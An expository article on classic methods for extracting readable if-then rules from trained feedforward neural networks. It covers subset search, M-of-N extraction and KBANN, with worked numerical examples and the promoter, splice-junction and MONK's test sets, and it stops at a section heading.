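# Extracting symbolic rules from the units and weights of trained neural networks

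## What it means to extract rules from a trained network

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. The first method dates from 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, reports that many more methods appeared during the 1990s, that the field then shrank, and that it has grown again with the recent interest in explaining AI systems.

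*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can comprehend and that closely approximates the network's predictions. These requirements conflict. A full list of the weights captures the predictions but is incomprehensible to people, while a single short rule may be easy to comprehend but approximate the predictions poorly.

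### Units, weights and thresholds

A feedforward network consists of layers of simple processing units with weighted links between them. The input units hold the features of a case, the output units give the answer, and one or more layers of hidden units lie in between. Signals travel in one direction, from input to output. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its link, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold. It then passes the result through a fixed function, most often the sigmoid:

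net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … − threshold

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the incoming activations, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the weighted sum equals the threshold. It approaches 1 as the sum rises above the threshold and 0 as the sum falls below it.

An example is a unit A with true-or-false inputs B, C, D and E, weights of 4, 4, 4 and −4, and a threshold of 6. The weights follow the pattern of an illustration in Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), with three equal links and a fourth of opposite sign. When B and C are true (1) and D and E are false (0), the weighted sum is 4 + 4 = 8, the net input is 8 − 6 = 2, and the activation is about 0.88. If E also becomes true, the sum drops to 4, the net input to −2 and the activation to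 about 0.12. Craven adds a bias to the weighted sum where Towell and Shavlik subtract one, so the threshold is Craven's bias with its sign reversed.

A propositional rule draws a conclusion from true-or-false conditions joined with "and", "or" and "not". Each condition in the if-part is an antecedent. One rule for the example unit is "if B and C and not E, then A". It is valid because B and C contribute 8, E contributes nothing and D can only add to the sum, so the sum always exceeds 6. It is also as general as a valid rule can be, because without any one of its three antecedents, the sum could fall to 4 and the rule would be wrong for some inputs. The rule does lose some information, since it treats A as simply true while the next layer receives 0.88.

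Craven points out that an exact set of rules always exists for a network with discrete inputs and a fixed set of output classes, because the number of possible input combinations is finite. The example unit has four binary inputs, which allow 16 combinations. Its activation passes one half for 5 of them, so five rules with four antecedents each would describe it completely. Thirty binary inputs allow more than a billion combinations, so extraction is useful only if a much shorter list of rules exists and someone can find it.

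The weights come from training, and the standard training method of the period was backpropagation. The program runs a training case through the network and uses a cost function to measure how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the cost. For a link into an output unit, this follows directly from the error at that unit. For a link into a hidden unit, the program adds up the hidden unit's effects on all the units it feeds, scaling each effect by the connecting weight and by the slope of the receiving unit's sigmoid. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats the cycle. Towell and Shavlik allowed up to 500 presentations of every example.

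Training does nothing to make a network's weights readable. Craven observed that a typical network had hundreds or thousands of weights, and that the effect of one input could depend on the values of others. Networks also often learned distributed representations, in which a pattern over many hidden units represents a meaningful feature and each unit helps represent several features.

### Why researchers wanted rules

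Part of the demand for rule extraction came from expert systems, which answer specialist questions by applying if-then rules and can display the rules behind a conclusion. A neural network learns from examples and needs no hand-written rules, but it has nothing comparable to display. Duch's tutorial *Understanding the data* lists among its early papers a 1988 one by Saito and Nakano on a neural network used as an expert system for medical diagnosis.

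Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Zilke's 2015 master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, quotes their argument that in safety-critical uses such as airlines and power stations, the user should be able to validate the network's output under all possible input conditions. Agreement between the rules and the network on a sample of test cases does not meet this strict standard.

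Towell and Shavlik also wanted to reuse what a network had learned. Knowledge stored as weights is difficult to transfer to another network and nearly impossible to transfer to a different kind of learning program. Craven gave scientific discovery as another reason to extract rules, since readable rules might reveal relationships in the data that nobody had noticed.

Rules can be learned directly from the data, without a network. Craven justified starting from a network on the grounds that, on some problems, networks predicted better than the rule-learning and tree-learning programs of the time. A user who wanted both good predictions and an explanation then had a reason to extract rules from a network. This argument holds only where the network predicts better and the extracted rules keep that advantage.

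### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods

Andrews and colleagues sorted extraction methods along five dimensions: the form of the rules, the method's view into the network, its portability across types of network and training, the quality of the rules, and the cost of computing them. Later surveys mostly took up the view into the network, for which the 1995 paper's term is translucency. It has three classes:

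- Decompositional extraction derives rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights and then combines them.
- Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a whole and describes only how its outputs depend on its inputs.
- Eclectic extraction mixes the two approaches.

Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) refined the scheme three years later in *The truth will come to light*. In the meantime, Craven had drawn a similar distinction between local and global methods. Local methods split a network into single-layer pieces and extract rules for each, while global methods describe the output classes directly in terms of the inputs. He considered local methods less widely applicable but thought they usually needed less computation. El Mekkaoui and colleagues match global methods with pedagogical ones, and local methods with both decompositional and eclectic ones.

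Authors disagree about where particular methods belong. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) tests rules by using the weights to calculate the range in which each unit's activation must lie. This method needs every weight in the network, so it hardly treats the network as a black box. Yet *X-TREPAN* (2015) gives it as an example of the black-box approach, and Zilke also classifies it as pedagogical.

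M-of-N extraction produces rules that hold when at least M of N listed antecedents are true. It closely fits the definition of decompositional extraction because it forms a rule for every hidden and output unit from that unit's weights. Zilke nonetheless lists it as eclectic, perhaps because it also runs training examples through the network to decide which groups of weights to discard.

The origin of the pedagogical approach is debatable. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits it to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik. But Saito and Nakano had already tested candidate rules in 1988 by setting the inputs and checking the network's answer, and Craven himself counts their method as global. The 1994 date is right only if "pedagogical" means treating extraction as a learning task in which the network supplies the answers.

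| Method | Information used | What the rules connect | Where authors file it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset search | Weights of each unit | Each unit to the units that feed it | Local (Craven); decompositional (*X-TREPAN*) |
| M-of-N extraction | Weights of each unit, and training examples | Each unit to the units that feed it | Local (Craven); eclectic (Zilke) |
| Thrun's interval method | Weights of the whole network | Inputs to outputs | Global (Craven); pedagogical (Zilke) |
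| Saito and Nakano's method | The network's answers | Inputs to outputs | Global (Craven); akin to subset search (Towell and Shavlik) |

The table separates two properties that the labels combine: the information a method uses and whether its rules mention hidden units. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) presents translucency as a spectrum, with decompositional methods at one end. Thrun's method does not fit naturally on a single spectrum, because it depends on the weights throughout but produces rules that don't mention hidden units.

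### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Accuracy is the share of cases on which the rules, or the network, give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Five invented cases show how the two can come apart:

| Case | Correct answer | Network | Rules | Do rules and network agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
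| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | No |

The network and the rules each classify four of the five cases correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80%. They agree on only three cases, so the rules' fidelity to the network is 60%. These rules might be good enough for someone who only needs a classifier, but they don't explain why the network fails on case 4.

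High fidelity can also be weak evidence that the rules work the way the network does. Rules and network necessarily agree wherever both are correct, so if each is correct on 95% of cases, fidelity is at least 90% even if the two work in entirely different ways. Agreement on the network's mistakes is more revealing. On splice-junction training examples (DNA data described below), Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules matched the network on 95% of the cases it got right and 31% of those it got wrong.

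Comprehensibility is harder to define. Andrews and colleagues equated it with size, so a set with fewer rules and antecedents counts as easier to understand. Zilke used the same measure for comparison, but acknowledged objections that it is too crude. A rule with two antecedents is short, but a reader learns little from it if both are hidden units with no known meaning. Towell and Shavlik also counted rules and antecedents, then examined individual rules to see whether they made biological sense.

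### Three recurring test sets

Two of the standard test sets come from molecular biology. Towell and Shavlik chose them because each came with classified examples and an approximately correct set of rules from the biological literature, a combination few real problems had.

Promoters are short stretches of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds to start the expression of a gene. The promoter data set has 106 sequences, 53 with a promoter and 53 without. Each sequence has 57 positions, and each position holds one of the four nucleotides A, G, T and C. The network has one input unit for each nucleotide at each position, or 228 in total. The rules from the literature require particular nucleotides at particular positions, such as TTGACA starting 36 positions before the point where transcription of the gene begins. These rules are far too strict. Before training, they classify every sequence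 as a non-promoter, which gives 50% accuracy. Because the data set is small, one sequence changes accuracy by almost a full percentage point.

Splice junctions are the points at which cells of higher organisms cut out superfluous genetic material when making a protein. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik introduced recognizing them as a learning problem in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*. The data consist of 3,190 sequences of 60 nucleotides. About a quarter have a boundary at their centre where retained DNA is followed by superfluous DNA, another quarter have the reverse boundary, and the remaining half have neither. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 of the 3,190 sequences at random because of limits on computing. The 21 textbook rules that accompany the data classify 61% of the examples correctly.

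In the biological problems nobody knows the complete correct rules. The MONK's problems remove that difficulty. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, created them to compare learning programs, and named them after the monks of the Belgian priory that hosted a summer school on machine learning. The cases are imaginary robots with six features:

- head shape: round, square or octagonal
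- body shape: round, square or octagonal
- smiling: yes or no
- holding: a sword, a balloon or a flag
- jacket colour: red, yellow, green or blue
- wearing a tie: yes or no

The six features allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 different robots. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. In the second, it belongs if exactly two of its six features take the first value listed. The training sets for these two problems contain 124 and 169 robots. A third problem includes deliberate errors in the training data, and Towell and Shavlik left it out of their tests.

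The first rule is easy to write as four short if-then rules, one for each matching shape and one for the red jacket. The second takes 15 rules of six antecedents each, one for each pair of features, although it can also be expressed as a single rule that counts true antecedents. In the 1991 comparison, networks trained by backpropagation classified all 432 robots correctly on both problems. Researchers could therefore compare their extracted rules with the true rule on every possible case.

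## Subset search, which reads each hidden unit as a set of if-then rules

Subset search finds combinations of inputs that push a unit's weighted sum over its threshold regardless of the other inputs, and writes each combination as an if-then rule. When every input is 0 or 1, each link adds either its full weight or nothing, so the sum depends only on which inputs are on. A complete list of these combinations therefore specifies exactly when the unit turns on.

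The best argument for subset search is that it calculates rules directly from the weights, without estimation. A valid rule holds for every input the unit could receive, including combinations absent from training. In principle, the method could therefore meet the strict demand that users be able to validate a network under all possible input conditions.

The same reasoning extends to deeper layers if hidden units also have activations near 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik considered this condition mild because a slight change to the sigmoid makes it behave almost like a switch. Sethi and Yoo observe in their patent, *System for converting neural network to rule-based expert system*, that units often end up at extreme values after training. Craven objected that many hidden units use intermediate values. Where the condition holds, each hidden or output unit is a logical function of the units that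 feed it, and the rules for all the units together describe the network.

### Drawing conclusions from incomplete information

An early form of this reasoning came from expert systems. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) used a program called MACIE, which answers questions using a trained network and justifies its conclusions with if-then rules, although the network contains none.

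MACIE often has to reach a conclusion when the user knows only some of the inputs. A true input counts as +1 and a false one as −1, while an unknown input adds nothing to the sum for the time being. In Gallant's small example, three possible conclusions compete and the one with the highest sum wins. The user knows only that V2 is true:

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Current sum |
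|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 is 7 ahead of G2. V1's weights for these two conclusions differ by 1, as do V3's, so the two unknown inputs can change the gap by at most 2. The program can therefore reject G2. It then prompts the user for the value of V3. If V3 is true, G1 rises to 6 and G3 falls to 0, and V1 can change that gap by only 1, so G1 wins. If V3 is false, G3 wins.

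The first outcome can be written as the rule "if V2 and V3, then G1". V1 does not appear because neither of its values could change the result. Subset search applies this reasoning to every possible set of conditions, whereas MACIE applies it to one user's case.

### The algorithm

The simplest version tries single inputs, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on. It writes a rule for every set that guarantees the unit turns on. At the end it deletes subsumed rules, which cover only cases that a more general rule already covers.

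Towell and Shavlik's program, called SUBSET, deals with positive and negative weights separately. For each hidden and output unit, it takes these steps:

1. Find sets of positively weighted links whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
2. For each of these positive sets, find the smallest sets of negatively weighted links that would bring the sum back below the threshold.
3. Write a rule that turns the unit on when everything in the positive set is true and none of its negative sets is entirely true.

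The example unit has weights of 4 from B, C and D, a weight of −4 from E, and a threshold of 6. No single link is enough. The pairs B and C, B and D, and C and D each supply 8, which is 2 more than the threshold. Since E can take away 4, all three rules need the condition "not E". B, C and D together supply 12, which is 6 more than the threshold, so E can't turn the unit off and the rule needn't mention it. The result is four rules:

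- If B and C and not E, then A.
- If B and D and not E, then A.
- If C and D and not E, then A.
- If B and C and D, then A.

The program has to keep the set of all three positive links, even though two of them exceed the threshold, because the third offsets the negative link from E. The simple version also finds a fifth rule, "if B and C and D and not E, then A", but the last rule on the list makes it redundant. The four remaining rules cover all five input combinations that turn the unit on.

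Negative sets can contain more than one link. Suppose a positive set exceeds the threshold by 2, and three negative links have weights of −1.5 each. Any one of them leaves the unit on, but any two would turn it off. SUBSET handles this by inventing a condition Z. It writes a rule concluding Z for each of the three pairs, then a main rule that requires the positive set and "not Z". The rules remain exact, but a reader now has to follow four of them to see when this positive set turns the unit on.

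### How the weights narrow the search

For each of a unit's n inputs, a rule can require the input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. This gives 3ⁿ candidate rules, or 81 for the example unit.

The signs of the weights eliminate most of the candidate rules. Activations are never negative, so an input with a positive weight can only raise the sum, and requiring that input to be false never helps turn the unit on. Likewise, requiring an input with a negative weight to be true never helps. A rule therefore either includes each input in its one useful form or leaves it out, which reduces the number of candidates to 2ⁿ, or 16 for the example unit. For a unit with 20 inputs, the count drops from about 3.5 billion to about 1 million. Towell and Shavlik credit this saving to Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991).

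The saving applies only to single units. In a network with a hidden layer, an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. A search for rules that connect inputs directly to outputs may therefore have to consider both each input and its negation, which returns the number of candidates to 3ⁿ.

A program can also shorten the search by trying the inputs in order of weight, largest first. Craven points out that if the input with the largest weight can't turn the unit on by itself, no other single input can, so the program can go straight to larger sets.

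Sethi and Yoo first give all the weights the same sign. In the example unit, a link of −4 from E has the same effect as a link of +4 from "not E" and a threshold 4 higher. The unit then has four links of weight 4 and a threshold of 10, so any three of the four conditions turn it on. This gives the same four rules as before without a separate search for negative links.

Their program then decides on one input at a time. It tracks the sum so far and the most and least that the undecided inputs could add. If adding the most would still leave the sum below the threshold, the program abandons that line of search. For example, once it has left out both B and C, the remaining two inputs can supply only 8 of the 10 needed.

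Craven reports a bound that the two researchers published in 1994. With the inputs in order of weight, the number of sets that the program examines grows no faster than

√(2n/π) × 2ⁿ/n

For 20 inputs, this expression gives about 187,000, far fewer than the 1,048,576 possible sets, but the figure still nearly doubles with each additional input.

### Testing the whole network or one unit at a time

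Saito and Nakano published the first of these methods in 1988. They tested their rules on the whole network. Their rules connected inputs directly to outputs because, as Towell and Shavlik explain, the hidden units had no names. To test a candidate rule, their program ran the network twice. In the first run, it turned on the inputs that the rule required to be true and turned off all the others. In the second, it also turned on the inputs that the rule required to be false. The program accepted the rule if the network predicted the class in the first run but not in the second.

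Gallant developed his expert systems further in 1988 and 1993. The 1993 method, as Craven describes it, also tested rules on the whole network, but its test was stricter. It fixed the inputs named in the rule and let the others take any allowed value. It then calculated the range of possible activations for each hidden unit and, from those ranges, the range for each output. A rule passed only if the network gave the same answer across the entire range.

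Gallant's test never accepts a wrong rule, but it can reject a correct one because it treats the hidden units as independent. Suppose one hidden unit is on when X is true, another is on when X is false, and either one turns on the output. The output is then always on. But when X is unknown, the test allows for both hidden units being off at once, which can never happen. It therefore fails to confirm that the output is always on, and accepts only the narrower rules "if X" and "if not X".

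Fu's KT algorithm worked unit by unit. It could find both confirming rules and disconfirming rules, which give conditions under which a conclusion is false. "If not B and not C, then not A" is a disconfirming rule for the example unit, since D alone can supply only 4. The unit has six such rules, each with two antecedents. Fu reported success with the algorithm on a network that detects wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, from infrared sensor readings.

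| Version | Year | What the program tests | How it limits the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and Nakano | 1988 | Whole network, in two runs | Maximum number of antecedents; only combinations found in the training data |
| Fu's KT algorithm | 1991 | Each unit | Maximum number of antecedents |
| Towell and Shavlik's SUBSET | 1993 | Each unit | Maximum number of rules |
| Gallant's interval test | 1993 | Whole network, over ranges of activations | Maximum number of antecedents |
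| Sethi and Yoo's tree search | 1994 | Each unit | Order and size of the weights |

The boundary between the two groups is not always clear. Craven lists a unit-by-unit method of Gallant's as well as the interval test. Craven also counts Fu's method as local, but Sethi and Yoo criticize both Fu and Gallant for explaining outputs only in terms of inputs, which does not show what the hidden units have learned. The disagreement may arise because unit-by-unit rules become input-output rules once a program replaces each hidden unit with the conditions that turn it on. This replacement can also increase the number of rules. If an output requires two hidden units and each has four rules, the program has to write out 16 combinations before any simplification.

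### Why there can be too many rules

Faster searching can't help when the correct list of rules is itself too long. Consider a unit with 20 inputs of equal positive weight that turns on when any 10 of them are on. Every set of 10 inputs makes a valid rule. No antecedent is superfluous, because nine inputs are not enough, and no rule is redundant, because each is the only one that covers the case in which exactly its own 10 inputs are on. The number of rules is

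20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

No unit with 20 binary inputs can have more of these minimal rules. Sethi and Yoo's bound is close to this number because it approximates the same quantity. One short sentence can describe the unit, but a complete list of its conjunctive rules would fill a long book.

Many small weights can cause the same trouble. Suppose the example unit had 20 more links, each with a weight of −0.3. When B and C are on and the other original inputs are off, the sum exceeds the threshold by 2. Any seven of the new links would then turn the unit off, and there are 77,520 ways to choose those seven. A program that ignores these links produces short rules that are sometimes wrong, while one that includes them produces an enormous list. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the differences between extracted rules and networks to the combined effect of such low-weight links.

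Saito and Nakano ran into this problem with a medical diagnosis network that had 23 outputs. Although they allowed at most four antecedents per rule, they extracted more than 400 rules for a single output, according to Towell and Shavlik. If the other outputs had produced as many, the full set would have contained over 9,000 rules. A doctor could check any one of these rules, but could hardly use all of them to understand how the network makes its diagnoses.

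### The effects of limiting the search

The usual response was to limit the number of antecedents in a rule. With a limit of four, a search of a single unit with 20 inputs has only 6,196 candidates to consider, or 87,441 if it does not use the signs of the weights. Craven notes that for a fixed limit, the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, although it still grows exponentially as the limit rises.

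Such a limit can miss every valid rule. With a limit of four antecedents, the search would find no rules for the unit that needs 10 of its 20 inputs. Concluding that the unit never turns on would be wrong for 616,666 of the 1,048,576 possible input combinations, or about 59%. A limit of two would also exclude all four of the example unit's rules, because each has three antecedents.

A limit could also cause Saito and Nakano's method to accept wrong rules. Suppose the example unit has another input F, with a weight of −4 like E's. When D is off, B and C now turn the unit on only if both E and F are off. If the program allows only one negated antecedent, it may test "if B and C and not E, then A". In the first run, B and C are on, the sum is 8 and the unit turns on. In the second run, E is also on, the sum is 4 and the unit turns off. The rule passes, but it is wrong when F is on and D is off,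 a case that neither run includes. Craven gives a similar example with a limit of two negated antecedents. A program that checks the weights unit by unit would detect that F can still turn the unit off.

Saito and Nakano also considered only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training data. This saved time, but the search could never find a rule about a combination missing from that data. The weights also determine how the network responds to unfamiliar cases, so their method gave up part of what makes subset search attractive. Sethi and Yoo's method needs only the weights and no training examples, which they presented as an advantage.

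Towell and Shavlik rejected a fixed limit on antecedents, since a limit that suits one problem may be wrong for another. Judging by the textbook rules for one of their DNA problems, even the lowest safe limit could require the program to consider more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules instead. SUBSET uses a branch-and-bound search, which discards groups of candidates that cannot contain a solution. It stops when it has found a fixed number of positive sets for a unit and a fixed number of negative sets for each positive set. With limits of 10 and 3, for example, it could write at most 10 × (1 + 3) = 40 rules for one unit. Long rules remain possible, but the program may stop before it finds all the positive sets, and so miss cases in which the unit turns on. It may also miss negative sets, in which case its rules turn the unit on when it should be off.

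The limits they chose produced about 300 rules for each DNA problem, and they acknowledged that matching the network more closely would generally require many more. They wrote this version of SUBSET themselves as a "straw man" to compare with their own new method, so its weak results on the DNA data partly reflect the limits they set. Still, they considered subset algorithms the best in the published literature at the time, and they pointed out that 300 rules is fewer than many hand-written expert systems contain.

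Some of the rule sets' length came from repetition. In a shortened set of promoter rules, three rules described the region around 35 positions before the start of transcription. One required conditions a and b, another a and d, and the third b and d. Together they required at least two of the three conditions to be true.

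## M-of-N extraction and networks built from rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that several rules from subset search could often be replaced by a single "at least M of N" condition, as the three promoter rules could, and they designed an extraction method to look for such conditions. The method assumes that many of a unit's links have roughly equal weights, so the number of active inputs matters more than which ones they are. An M-of-N rule is the natural description of such a unit.

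The example unit fits this description, since any three of its four conditions turn it on. The four rules from subset search therefore collapse into one:

- If at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A.

The saving grows with the number of inputs. For the unit that needs any 10 of its 20 inputs, one M-of-N rule replaces all 184,756 conjunctive rules.

M-of-N rules also cover the ordinary cases in which all the antecedents must be true (M equals N) or any one of them is enough (M is 1). Towell and Shavlik cited earlier experiments in which neural networks learned M-of-N concepts well. They also suggested that such rules might suit promoters because hydrogen bonds can form between DNA and a protein at several sites, and a promoter can work if enough of them form.

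### Building a network from rules

Towell and Shavlik built the network from rules so that its hidden units would have meaningful names. Their program KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, dates from Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier's *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1990). KBANN compiles a set of rules into a network, and training then corrects the network to fit the examples. Extraction turns the corrected network back into rules.

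The starting rules can be incomplete or partly wrong. They must be propositional, and no conclusion may depend on itself, even indirectly. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the procedure in full. Each known fact becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit and each final conclusion an output unit. A link of weight ω runs to each conclusion from every antecedent that must be true, and a link of weight −ω from every antecedent that must be false. They usually set ω to 4, which worked well in their experiments. The threshold depends on how the antecedents combine:

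AND: threshold = (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of antecedents that must be true

OR: threshold = ω/2

For an AND unit, the weighted sum is Pω when every antecedent holds, which is ω/2 above the threshold. If a required antecedent is false or a forbidden one is true, the sum drops by ω and falls below the threshold. For an OR unit, any one antecedent that holds contributes ω, which is enough to exceed the threshold.

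KBANN also accepts M-of-N conditions in its starting rules. For "2 of {B, C, D, E}" it sets the threshold to 3ω/2. All these settings follow the same pattern:

threshold = (M − K − ½)ω, where K is the number of negated antecedents

With ω at 4, the rule "if B and C and D and not E, then A" produces a unit with weights of 4, 4, 4 and −4 and a threshold of 10. The example unit has the same weights but a threshold of 6. If training lowered the threshold to 6 without changing the weights, the rule would require any three of the four conditions instead of all four. The promoter rules changed in much the same way. The original rules required every listed nucleotide to match, but the extracted ones tolerated some mismatches.

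### Alternatives, added links and training

A conclusion with several rules needs extra units. Suppose it follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven fed a single unit, the weights of the first three would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would the weights of the other four. All seven weights would then add up to more than twice the threshold. If the conditions were regrouped into {1, 2, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}, the weights of at least one group would therefore exceed the threshold, although neither group contains a complete rule. No choice of weights can avoid this, so KBANN gives each alternative its own unit and joins the alternatives with an OR unit.

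The 1994 paper illustrates the translation with a small set of rules, whose letters have no connection with the example unit:

- If B and Z, then A.
- If C and D, then B.
- If E and F and G, then B.
- If Y and not X, then Z.
- If S and T, then Y.

B has two rules, so KBANN creates the units B′ and B″. With ω at 4, the formulas give these settings:

| Unit | Turns on when | Incoming weights | Threshold |
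|---|---|---|---|
| Y | S and T | 4, 4 | 6 |
| Z | Y and not X | 4, −4 | 2 |
| B′ | C and D | 4, 4 | 6 |
| B″ | E and F and G | 4, 4, 4 | 10 |
| B | B′ or B″ | 4, 4 | 2 |
| A | B and Z | 4, 4 | 6 |

Suppose C, D, S and T are true and the other inputs are false. Y and B′ each have a net input of 8 − 6 = 2 and an activation of 0.88. Z and B each receive 4 × 0.88 = 3.52, which gives an activation of 0.82. A receives 4 × (0.82 + 0.82), or about 6.57, which gives an activation of 0.64. The network reaches the same conclusion as the rules, but the signal weakens at each level. Treating the units as on or off is therefore an approximation even before training begins.

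KBANN next adds input units for features that an expert considers relevant but the rules don't mention, and it can add hidden units if the user asks. It numbers each unit by the length of its longest path from an input, then links every unit to all the units one level higher. The new links start with a weight of zero and let training use evidence that the rules ignored. The program then adds a small random number to every weight and threshold, because units with identical connections would otherwise receive identical corrections. A user can also mark some rules as definitions, which training must leave unchanged.

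Training such a network poses an unusual problem, since it starts out with confident answers that may be wrong. The original promoter rules, for instance, reject all 106 sequences. The usual cost function squares the difference between an output unit's activation a and the correct answer d. Its correction is proportional to

(a − d) × a × (1 − a)

The factor a × (1 − a) comes from the slope of the sigmoid, which is almost flat near 0 and 1. An output of 0.01 that should be 1 therefore receives a correction of only about 0.01. Towell and Shavlik used the cross-entropy cost function instead:

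cost = −[d log a + (1 − d) log(1 − a)]

With natural logarithms, the slope cancels, so the correction is proportional to a − d. For the same output, it is 0.99, about 100 times as large.

### The six steps of M-of-N extraction

The extraction program, called MOFN, assumes that units are close to fully on or fully off, as subset search does. It also assumes that training has not greatly changed what each unit means, so that an extracted rule can keep the name of the original conclusion. It then takes six steps:

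1. **Cluster the links.** For each hidden and output unit, the program starts with every link in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest weights. It stops when no two groups are closer than 0.25.
2. **Average the weights.** It gives every link the average weight of its group.
3. **Eliminate unimportant groups.** An arithmetic test removes any group that can never change whether the unit turns on. A second test uses the training examples. The program switches off each group in turn and removes those whose absence never changes the unit's answer.
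4. **Retrain the thresholds.** The earlier steps may have changed when units turn on, so the program freezes the weights and adjusts the thresholds by backpropagation. It also multiplies the net input by 5 or more before applying the sigmoid, which makes each unit behave more like a switch. A net input of 0.5 now gives an activation of 0.92 instead of 0.62.
5. **Extract the rules.** It writes each unit as an inequality that compares a weighted count of true antecedents with the threshold.
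6. **Simplify the rules.** It looks for combinations of counts that exceed the threshold and writes them as rules without weights. If this would take more than five rules, it keeps the inequality.

The first published account of the method, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives an example with seven links and a threshold of 10.9. Three links have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and the other four have weights between 1.0 and 1.2. Clustering the links and averaging the weights in each cluster gives the three links from A, C and F a weight of 6.1 and the other four a weight of 1.1.

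The four weak links can add at most 4.4. With one strong link on, the sum can therefore reach only 10.5, which is too little. With two strong links on, it is already 12.2, which is enough without any help. The weak links can never change the outcome, so the program removes them. The unit becomes

10.9 < 6.1 × (number true of {A, C, F})

and the final rule is "at least 2 of {A, C, F}". Retraining the threshold is unnecessary here.

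A unit can also keep two groups that both matter. The 1993 paper includes this inequality:

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true of {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (number true of {X, Y, Z})

Two antecedents from the first group supply 10.2. One from the first and two from the second supply 12.1, while all three from the second supply 10.5. One from each group supplies only 8.6. The program can therefore replace the inequality with three rules:

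- At least 2 of {B, C, D, E}.
- At least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}.
- X and Y and Z.

Subset search would need 19 conjunctive rules for the same unit: six for the first line, 12 for the second and one for the third. However, the short version depends on small margins. If the threshold were 10.3 instead of 10.0, two antecedents from {B, C, D, E} would no longer be enough by themselves.

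The treatment of negative links can make the output slightly longer than necessary. In the example unit, E's weight of −4 is far from the three weights of 4, so its link forms its own group. The six steps would give two rules, "at least 3 of {B, C, D}" and "at least 2 of {B, C, D} and not E". To get the single rule "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}", the program would first have to replace E with "not E", as Sethi and Yoo did in their subset search.

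### What averaging changes

Averaging can also introduce errors. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, show a unit with a threshold of 10, three links of about 6 and four weaker links of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. Their extracted rule gives each weaker link a weight of 3.2. The links of 3.5, 3.3 and 3.3 supply 10.1 in the original unit, just enough to turn it on, but only 9.6 in the rule, so the rule misses this case.

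A new threshold can't fully correct the rule. Once the four weaker links have equal weights, any threshold accepts either every set of three or none, whereas the original unit accepts exactly one. Retraining can only find the threshold that gives the lower error on the training examples.

M-of-N extraction therefore gives up the guarantee that made subset search attractive in principle. The inequalities from the fifth step exactly describe the network as altered by the first four steps, not the original network. The second elimination test can make the rules differ further from the original, because it may discard a group that matters only for inputs missing from the training data.

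Towell and Shavlik accepted these changes because an exact copy of the network would be no easier to read than the network. On new cases from their DNA problems, the altered version was about as accurate as the original. They suggested that extraction removed weak links that reflected accidental patterns in the training examples.

### Why it is faster than subset search

Towell and Shavlik describe MOFN's running time as approximately cubic in the number of links per unit, while subset search takes exponential time. Doubling the number of links from 20 to 40 multiplies cubic time by eight and the number of possible sets of links by about a million.

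In their breakdown, clustering takes time proportional to u × l² for u units with l links each, and elimination takes time proportional to n × u × l for n training examples. Most of the other steps take time proportional to u × l. The exception is retraining the thresholds, which they could not analyze precisely because it uses backpropagation. The cubic figure probably reflects Hinton's rule of thumb, which they cite, that backpropagation time usually grows with the cube of the number of links. In practice, retraining was fairly quick because the network usually had less than a tenth of its original links by then and only the thresholds could change.

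Grouping links by weight makes the search manageable. A unit with 20 links has 1,048,576 possible combinations of active inputs. If the links fall into two groups of 10, with equal weights within each group, only the number of active links in each group matters, which leaves 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of counts. If every weight formed its own group, the search would face the full number again. Networks from KBANN suit the method well because their weights start in three groups, near 4, −4 and zero. Towell and Shavlik found that training tends to leave the weights in loose clusters.

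### Weight templates

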